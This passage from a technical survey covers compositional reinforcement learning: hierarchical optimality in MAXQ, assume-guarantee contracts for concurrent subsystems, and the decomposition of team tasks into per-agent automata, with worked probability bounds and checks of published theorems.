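The improvement makes training less independent, because an engineer training A needs current value estimates for every subtask that might follow it. The version of the algorithm that trains the subtasks in parallel exchanges these estimates only between rounds, and it performed worse than the version that trains them together. Neither version produces a success bound, since both maximise discounted reward. But a designer could use the value estimates to find the bad exit states, remove them from A's exit set, and then train and test A separately as before.

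Skill chaining trains policies to follow one another in a particular order, so training does not need to cover every possible successor. Another approach, which Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute to Youngwoon Lee and colleagues (2018), keeps the existing policies unchanged and trains an extra transition policy for each subtask. This policy moves the robot from wherever the last policy finished to a good starting state for the next one. In the high-level model, the transition policy would be one more subsystem with its own success bound. It cannot help if the last policy finishes somewhere from which no good starting state is reachable, such as a pit.

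Handovers can also fail because the system does not detect that a subtask is over. *HeLM* (2026) describes a robot-manipulation system in which a high-level policy keeps a text memory and sends commands to a low-level policy. On new combinations of learned subtasks, the system completed 78% of subtasks on average. A version with image memory completed 65.7% and failed to detect the end of a subtask in three of the new tasks. At a 78% success rate per subtask, the robot would finish a chain of four independent subtasks 37% of the time.

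### The best policy for each subtask and for the whole task

Suppose a room has a near door and a far door, and the subtask is to leave by either one. The best policy for the near door reaches it with probability 0.99, and the best policy for the far door reaches it with probability 0.97. The next subsystem succeeds with probability 0.90 from the near door and 0.99 from the far door.

| Policy | Leaves the room | Real success of the pair | Guarantee with one number each |
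|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891 | 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891 |
| Far door | 0.97 | 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.960 | 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873 |

The near-door policy is more likely to complete the subtask, but only the far-door policy meets a task requirement of 0.95. The guarantee ranks the two policies in the wrong order because the next subsystem's single bound has to cover both doors. Training the first subsystem to maximise its own success probability would therefore make the whole system worse.

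*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes these two kinds of optimality. In MAXQ, a programmer arranges subtasks in a hierarchy, where each subtask can call those below it. A set of policies is recursively optimal if each policy is the best for its own subtask, given the policies below it. It is hierarchically optimal if no other set that fits the hierarchy does better on the whole task. The near-door policy is recursively optimal and the far-door policy is hierarchically optimal. According to the companion paper, *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the MAXQ learning algorithm converges to the recursively optimal policy, so more training would not lead it to the far door.

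A recursively optimal policy is easier to reuse, because its definition does not depend on what comes after the subtask. The programmer can make it suit the whole task by adding what Dietterich calls a pseudo-reward, a bonus that depends on the state in which the subtask ends. Here, a bonus of 0.90 at the near door and 0.99 at the far one would make the far-door policy the best for the subtask too. These bonuses are the next subsystem's success probabilities, so they would have to change if the next room did. The extra reward in robust subtask learning is a pseudo-reward based on the worst possible next subtask instead of a particular one.

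The designer can also replace the subsystem with two, one for each door, and let the meta-policy choose between them. This fits the framework of Neary and colleagues without changing the theorem, provided the next room also has a separate subsystem, with its own bound, for each door. The high-level model then gives the correct 0.960 for the far door. A trade-off curve extends this solution to rooms where many balances between the exits might be useful.

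A hierarchically optimal system may perform worse than the best possible policy, because the hierarchy can rule that policy out. In the rolling-ball labyrinth, the ball has to slow to 0.5 metres per second at every handover. A monolithic policy could let it roll through an open doorway at full speed and finish sooner. The delay is harmless because the task specification has no time limit, but a designer who added a tight deadline might have to allow faster handovers, then retrain and retest the policies.

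## Subsystems that act at the same time

In every system so far, only one subsystem has run at a time, and its entry set covered the states where the previous subsystem might stop. If two robots move through a building at the same time, each can affect the other at every step, for example by blocking a corridor or opening a gate. Each robot's success then depends on more than its starting state, so its requirement has to include an assumption about what the other robot does during the run.

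In a chain, subsystem A finishes before subsystem B starts, so B relies on A but A never relies on B. When two robots run at the same time, each may rely on the other, and arguments that are sound for chains can fail.

### Contracts

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste et al., 2018) sets out a general theory of such mutual requirements. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) applies that theory's definitions to networks of controllers.

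A behaviour is a complete record of one run, including what every component does. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of behaviours. A component satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. When the assumption fails, the component may do anything, so the saturated form of the contract replaces G with G ∪ not-A, where not-A is the set of behaviours outside A. The definitions below use saturated contracts.

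Apart from its success bound, a subtask specification is a simple contract whose assumption is that the subsystem starts in the entry set and whose guarantee is that it reaches the exit set in time.

Contract C₂ refines contract C₁ if

A₁ ⊆ A₂ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

C₂ then assumes no more than C₁ and guarantees at least as much, so any component that satisfies C₂ can do what C₁ requires. For example, a designer can refine a subtask by enlarging its entry set or shrinking its exit set.

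The composition of two contracts has the guarantee and assumption

G = G₁ ∩ G₂,

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not-G.

The guarantee G requires both components to meet their own guarantees. The assumption describes what the two components together still require of their environment. It includes not-G because behaviours outside G cannot occur while both components satisfy their contracts, so the environment does not have to rule them out.

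A complete system has no surroundings to rely on, so its contract assumes nothing and A contains every behaviour. G is the task specification. A division into component contracts is correct if their composition refines this contract.

### Two robots that wait for each other

Suppose robots X and Y stand in front of separate gates, and the task is for both to pass. X's contract assumes that Y passes and guarantees that X passes. Y's contract is the mirror image. Four behaviours are possible:

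| Behaviour | X's contract | Y's contract | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | Satisfied | Satisfied | Done |
| Only X passes | Satisfied | Violated | Not done |
| Only Y passes | Violated | Satisfied | Not done |
| Neither passes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not done |

In the last row, each robot's assumption is false, so neither robot has broken its contract. The composed guarantee contains both the first row and the last, so the division is incorrect. For example, two robots that each wait for the other to go first would never move, but they would pass every test against their contracts.

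Kanno and colleagues prove exactly when this cannot happen. They use a graph with an arrow from one component to another if the second assumes something about the first that the first could violate. The division is correct if and only if each component's requirement implies everything its neighbours assume about it and the graph has no cycle. Here the arrows between X and Y form a cycle. The designer can break it by requiring X to pass regardless of what Y does, while still letting Y wait for X.

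### Induction over time

Forbidding every cycle of assumptions would rule out many sensible designs. For example, neighbouring traffic lights may each have to keep their queues short. Each can do so only if its neighbours do not send it too many cars at once, so the assumptions run in both directions. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same trap exists here. If every queue is already too long, every assumption is false, so a complete jam satisfies all the contracts.

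For safety requirements, which say that something bad never happens, induction over time removes the trap. The designer shows that

- every component is safe at step 0;
- if a component and its neighbours are safe at step t, the component is safe at step t + 1.

All the components are then safe at every step. They still depend on each other, but each guarantee depends only on what happened earlier.

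This argument works because a broken safety requirement always has a first step at which it breaks. Every component still met its requirement one step earlier, so no earlier violation by another component can explain the failure. A requirement such as "pass the gate eventually" has no such step, because a waiting robot could still pass later.

Under the stepwise rule, a guarantee must hold one step longer than the assumption has held. Suppose both robots must pass by a deadline, step T. At step T − 1, neither has missed the deadline, even if both are still waiting, so each must pass by step T without knowing whether the other will. A robot that waits for its partner violates this stricter contract, and a test can detect the violation. Kanno and colleagues trace the rule to work by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport in 1995, and they know of no method that constructs controllers satisfying it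 for general temporal-logic requirements.

### Neighbours as opponents

Kazemi and colleagues extend this reasoning to reinforcement learning and probabilities. In their model, each component has its own state and actions, and its next state also depends on the current states of its neighbours. Each component's requirement is a finite automaton, and the task is complete when all the automata accept. A component receives its neighbours' automaton states and a coarse label for each neighbour's current state, such as "between 10 and 20 cars waiting", but not the exact state.

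An optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time with full information, but with limited or no information about the neighbours, the problem is NP-hard for a fixed number of steps and undecidable without a time limit. Kazemi and colleagues therefore look for policies that guarantee a probability of success, even though that probability may be lower than the best possible.

To train component 1 alone, they replace its neighbour with an opponent. At every step:

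1. The opponent chooses a label for the neighbour from those that the neighbour's automaton allows.
2. The learner sees the label and chooses an action a₁.
3. The opponent chooses the worst exact state s₂ with that label.

Let q₁ and q₂ be the states of the two automata, and let v₁(s₁, q₁, q₂; n) be the success probability that component 1 can guarantee within n steps. This value is 1 once both automata have accepted, and 0 if no steps remain and they have not. Otherwise,

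v₁(s₁, q₁, q₂; n + 1) = min over labels, max over a₁, min over s₂ of Σ P₁(s₁, a₁, s₂, s₁′) v₁(s₁′, q₁′, q₂′; n),

where the sum covers every next state s₁′, and q₁′ and q₂′ are the automaton states after reading the current labels. Component 2 has a matching value v₂. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, with the resulting policies,

P(both requirements are met) ≥ v₁ × v₂.

The proof is by induction on n. Given the current states and actions, the two components transition independently, so the expected product of their values is the product of the expected values. Replacing the neighbour's real state with the worst one cannot increase either factor. Kazemi and colleagues prove the result for two components and say that the proof extends directly to larger networks.

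The inequality applies to the exact values, but a learner only estimates them. The algorithm, minimax Q-learning, converges to the exact values when there are finitely many states and actions and training covers every combination infinitely often. Most of the experiments need a version with neural networks, which is not guaranteed to converge to them.

#### Checking the bound

For example, two machines must both run for ten steps without failing. At each step, a machine keeps running with probability 0.995 if the other is lightly loaded, 0.99 if the other is heavily loaded, and 0.5 if the other has failed. The automata allow only the label "running", so the opponent can choose light or heavy load but not failure, and it always chooses heavy load. Each local value is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and their product is about 0.818.

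If both machines are heavily loaded throughout, the probability that both survive is 0.99²⁰, which equals the bound. If both are lightly loaded, the probability is about 0.905, so the bound still holds. The figure of 0.5 has no effect because the task has already failed by the time it applies.

Kazemi and colleagues also give a bound for components that cannot communicate. For this bound, the opponent may put the neighbour in any state, including failure, which lowers the guarantee for the two machines to 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. This is more pessimistic than necessary. The machines in this example never use information about each other, so the bound of 0.818 holds even without communication. A component can assume its neighbour has been safe so far without observing it.

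For tasks that require progress, the bound is often useless. Suppose each robot's gate opens only after the other robot has passed, except that each gate has an independent 1% chance of being open from the start. The task succeeds if at least one gate starts open, which has probability about 0.02. If the neighbour's automaton allows waiting, the opponent makes the neighbour wait forever and both local values are 0. If the automata include a deadline, the opponent lets the neighbour pass only at the last moment, too late for the learner to follow. The local values are then 0.01 each, and their product, 0.0001, is a correct lower bound but far below 0.02.

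Kazemi and colleagues restate their theorem in a form that looks more useful but is false in general. In this form, the guaranteed success probability is the product of two values, one for each component. Each value is the learner's lowest success probability over only those runs in which the neighbour meets its own requirement, which is the natural reading of an assume-guarantee contract. In the example with the gates and no deadline, a robot always gets through if its partner does, so the guaranteed probability would be 1 × 1, but the actual probability is about 0.02.

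A time limit does not fix it. Suppose two robots each turn left or right at random on the first step. On the second step, robot 1 succeeds if they turned the same way, and robot 2 succeeds if they turned different ways. If either robot's run is fixed in advance, the other succeeds with probability 0.5. The restated theorem implies that both succeed with probability at least 0.25, but they can never both succeed.

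The published proof treats the lowest value over fixed runs as equal to the value in the game. But in the game, the opponent chooses again at every step, after seeing what the learner has done. It can always pick the turn that makes robot 1 fail, so the game gives the correct bound of 0. The training algorithm solves the game, so it uses the sound version of the theorem.

#### The grid, the rooms and the traffic lights

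In the first experiment, two agents start at the top and bottom of a grid three squares wide and four high. They have to swap places without colliding. Movement is deterministic, so a pair of policies either always succeeds or always fails. After about ten minutes of training, each agent moved one square to its own side, went straight past the other and moved back to the middle. The situation is symmetric, so Kazemi and colleagues could train only one agent and mirror its policy for the other.

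The second experiment has sixteen heated rooms in a ring. Each room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and be between 21 and 22 degrees at some point. If a room is at temperature T, its neighbours are at L and R, and its heater runs at a fraction u of full power, the next temperature is

T + 0.45(L + R − 2T) + 0.045(−1 − T) + 0.09(50 − T)u.

Training again took about ten minutes. Because the rooms are identical, Kazemi and colleagues trained the policy on three of them and used it in all sixteen. They measured the success rate in 1,000 simulated runs at several stages of training.

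If every heater runs at 39.5% of full power, and a room and its neighbours are between 17 and 23 degrees, the equation puts the room between 17.4 and 22.9 degrees at the next step. By induction, every room stays in the permitted range. The proof for each room assumes only that its neighbours are also in range.

There is no such local proof for the visit to 21 degrees. An opponent restricted only by the neighbours' requirements can hold both neighbours at 17 degrees except when they visit 21, and can make them visit at different times. The room then never exceeds 20.96 degrees, even with its heater at full power. Unless it starts in the target band, its guaranteed success probability is 0, and so is the product for the whole ring. The task is nevertheless easy, because with all the heaters at 39.5%, every room is within 0.2 degrees of 21.5 after 40 steps from any starting temperatures in the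 permitted range. The local bound is 0 because it allows neighbours to behave in ways that no heated room in this building would. A coarse model of the neighbours, which the method can include, would limit the opponent and might restore some of the guarantee.

The third experiment has nine intersections in a three-by-three grid. Each must keep the number of cars waiting at its traffic light to at most 20 for 100 steps. Neighbouring intersections exchange only whether they have fewer than 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or more than 20. Training took 100 minutes. The approach suits this task much better than the requirement to reach 21 degrees, because this is purely a safety requirement.

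If all nine intersections had the same bound, each would need a guaranteed success probability of about 0.994 for the network to reach 0.95. The published success rates come from simulations of the trained policies running together. They are good evidence about this network but do not measure the local guarantees, which must hold even with the worst neighbour that still meets its requirement.

### Splitting a team's automaton

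In the work described so far, each component already has its own requirement, but a designer often starts with one task for the whole team. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes such a task with a reward machine, the kind of automaton that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced for a single robot.

In the paper's example, three agents have to get the first agent to a goal. The first agent presses a yellow button, which lets the second reach a green button. Pressing the green button clears the way for the third agent. The second and third agents then stand on a red button together, which lets the first agent reach the goal. The team's automaton has eight states and tracks all these events.

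The first agent needs only three of these events, "yellow pressed", "red pressed" and "goal reached", which make up its local event set. Projecting the team's automaton onto this set merges any two states joined by an event outside it, then merges further states wherever one event would otherwise lead from the same state to two different ones. The first agent's resulting task is to press the yellow button, wait for the red button to be pressed, and go to the goal.

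Parallel composition puts the projected automata back together. An event that several agents share must happen in all of their automata at once, while a private event changes only one. The division is correct if the composition is equivalent to the original automaton. The test for this equivalence, called bisimulation, looks for a way to pair the states of the two automata so that

- their initial states form a pair;
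- in each pair, either both states are final or neither is;
- any event possible in one state of a pair is possible in the other and leads to another pair.

Some tasks fail this test. Karimadini and Lin (2009), in *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, give an example with two events, e₁ and then e₂, where each agent knows only about its own. Say robot 1 must press a button before robot 2 passes a gate. Robot 1's projection is "press" and robot 2's is "pass". Neither projection specifies the order, so their composition also allows robot 2 to pass first, which the original task forbids. Adding "press" to robot 2's event set fixes this, but robot 1, or a sensor on the button, must then tell robot 2 about the press.

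Karimadini and Lin prove necessary and sufficient conditions for successfully dividing a task between two agents, and give a sufficient procedure for larger teams. *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* (2011) reports that the exact conditions generalise to any finite number of agents. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) relaxes the test by composing both sides with an automaton for known causal relationships before comparing them. For example, if the gate physically cannot open before someone presses the button, the forbidden order cannot occur and the original division is acceptable.

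When a division passes the test, the team completes its task if every agent completes its own. This is a statement about the order of events, and it does not say how likely success is. For undiscounted rewards, Neary, Xu and colleagues also derive lower and upper bounds on the team's value from the agents' individual values. If N agents succeed with probabilities p₁, …, p_N and their failures may be related in any way, the general rule is

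p₁ + … + p_N − (N − 1) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.98, the team succeeds with probability between 0.94 and 0.98. The lower limit comes from the additive rule for failure allowances, which remains valid when agents act at the same time. For the two robots that turn at random, the rule gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, where multiplication gave 0.25. But the individual probabilities must hold under the conditions of the team's actual runs, because an agent that is ready to use the red button cannot succeed if its partner arrives too late.

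The training method assumes that each agent's movements depend only on its own state and action. In a task where two agents must meet, it learned more than ten times faster than a single central learner. With ten agents, it quickly found a successful policy, while two other decentralised methods did not find one within the allotted training.

### One event at a time

A designer who uses projection has to choose the event sets and then test the result, perhaps many times. Klukas and Neary avoid this search by giving each occurrence of an event its own name.

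Klukas and Neary use the example of a maze in which agents that move like a chess knight, rook and king press coloured plates to open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. On one route, the team has to press the yellow plate twice. The first time, only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. The second time, the rook must press it while the knight holds down the blue plate. If both presses are the same event, every agent that has to track one must also track the other. Klukas and Neary therefore label each event with the automaton state in which it occurs. This makes the presses two separate events, which the designer can assign to different agents.

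They then build one small automaton for each indexed event, always with the same three states:

- armed, if the event may still occur later;
- active, if it can occur now;
- resolved, if the team can no longer need it.

For the robots with the button and the gate, the two automata look like this:

| State of the team's task | "Press" automaton | "Pass" automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Button not pressed | Active | Armed |
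| Button pressed | Resolved | Active |
| Robot 2 through the gate | Resolved | Resolved |

Each automaton includes its own event and any other event that changes its state. Pressing the button moves the "pass" automaton from armed to active, so that automaton includes the press. The construction therefore automatically includes the communication that was missing from the failed projection.

Klukas and Neary prove that the parallel composition of all these automata is the same as the original, except for its state names. Each event can occur only when its automaton is active, which happens in exactly one state of the team's task, so no event can occur out of order. The original automaton must be deterministic and have a single end state that the team can reach from every other state. This excludes an automaton with a permanent "violated" state, like the office robot's, unless the designer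 first removes that state.

#### From events to agents

Each contract covers one or more indexed events. It contains their combined automaton, a time limit and a required success probability for each event, and the rule for choosing the next event. To satisfy the contract, the assigned agents must meet the required probability from every entry state, as in a subtask specification. Klukas and Neary prove that if two components satisfy their contracts, together they satisfy the composed contract, provided that they cover different events and the assignment of agents is permitted. For example, an assignment is not permitted if it requires the knight to hold down the yellow and blue plates at the same time.

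This result follows immediately from two strong assumptions. The first is that only one event is in progress at any time. The second is that every agent not involved in that event follows an idle policy that does not disturb the environment or the active agents. The maze satisfies the second assumption because an idle piece stays where it is and several pieces can share a square. In a real building, a robot parked in a doorway would violate it.

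With these assumptions, the team carries out a chain of subtasks, and the agents depend on each other much as consecutive subsystems do. The circularity of the waiting robots cannot arise, because the dispatching rule always determines the next event and the agent responsible for it. The team takes longer, however, because two agents with unrelated jobs cannot do them at the same time. Klukas and Neary leave concurrent execution to future work.

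An extension of Neary and colleagues' bilinear program chooses the success requirements and assigns agents to events. In the maze, where moves go astray with probability 0.2, the program first chose the upper route. After 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded only 1% of the time at the first yellow plate and 55% of the time at the throne. The program then switched to the lower route and tried several assignments there, reassigning two of the king's plates to the knight. After 2.75 million steps, the estimated success probabilities for the six events on the route were 0.99, 1.00, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99.

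These estimates multiply to about 0.96, so the team only just met its target. The target was 95% of the best possible discounted reward, with a discount factor of 0.99 per event. The upper route has five events and the lower one six, and the extra event raises the required product from 0.95 to about 0.96. Each estimate came from 128 test runs, and the only published run of the complete team was a successful demonstration.

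Klukas and Neary state that their estimates are "not certified lower bounds on the worst-case success probabilities". Certification would need a confidence bound that covers every entry state. This is especially demanding under their formal definition because the knight pressing a plate gives no information about where the king is, so the king's next entry set includes every square where the king could be. But the tests sample only starting states that the agents can reach. A designer could close this gap by adding the king's position to the state that the previous event must produce.

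Klukas and Neary also timed the method on their three benchmark tasks. The median time for a short training run was 1.1 seconds on a button task with three agents, compared with 10 to 11 seconds for the three alternatives. On a cooking task with two agents, it was 132 seconds, compared with about 1,400. These are times for a fixed amount of training, not for reaching a given success rate. The alternatives also used a different learning algorithm, with neural networks instead of tables, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of contracts.

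### What the designer must know beforehand

The multi-agent methods differ greatly in how much knowledge they require. At one extreme, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every transition probability is known.

| Method | What the designer must know | How agents may affect each other |
|---|---|---|
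| Kazemi and colleagues | The automata and labels; a simulator replaces the transition probabilities | Through their states, at every step |
| Neary, Xu and colleagues | The team's automaton and each agent's events | Through shared events |
| Klukas and Neary | The team's automaton, its link to the environment, and idle policies | Only while they take part in the current event |
| Kanno and colleagues | Limits on the neighbours' inputs and, to build controllers, linear dynamics | Through their inputs, at every step |
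| Kalagarla and colleagues | All transition probabilities | Only through a shared reward |

Kalagarla and colleagues consider two agents that move independently. Each has its own temporal-logic requirement, but they share a reward that depends on both, such as a bonus for staying apart. Each agent assumes that the other will meet its requirement with at least a stated probability, and plans for the behaviour allowed by that assumption that would most reduce the shared reward. Each agent's planning problem becomes a linear program. Neither agent can affect whether the other meets its requirement, so the guarantees do not depend on each other and the reasoning is not circular.

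The probabilities combine by the additive rule. In one experiment, each agent had to succeed with probability at least 0.9, which guarantees that both succeed with probability at least 0.8. Because the agents are independent, multiplying the probabilities would also be valid and would give 0.81. On an eight-by-eight grid, a joint plan for both agents took about nine and a half hours to compute, while the two separate plans took 57 seconds and achieved 98.6% of the joint plan's reward. Kalagarla and colleagues leave unknown transition probabilities, the usual case in reinforcement learning, to future work.

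Kanno and colleagues do not need probabilities, because their controllers must succeed against every input that the assumptions permit. Their method also lets the designer choose which agents plan together. Agents in the same group share their plans, and each group treats its neighbours' inputs as an unknown disturbance. Planning is faster for small groups but must allow for more uncertainty.

They tested this trade-off on a simulated ring of twelve agents, each controlling a pump and two water tanks. Some agents have strict limits on their water levels and others have loose ones.

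| Grouping | Longest planning time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve single agents | 0.3 s | Most agents fail |
| Three groups of four | 5.3 s | One group fails |
| Two groups of six | 27 s | All succeed |
| One group of twelve | 162 s | All succeed |
| Four groups chosen to fit the requirements | 5.4 s | All succeed |

In the last grouping, no group has more than four agents. This grouping works because every agent that receives water from outside its group has loose limits and can tolerate the disturbance. Kanno and colleagues allow only one agent to make restrictive assumptions, or only one agent to be the subject of them, so that the designer can regroup the agents without rechecking the contracts. They prove that no weaker rule would keep every grouping correct on a one-way ring like this one.
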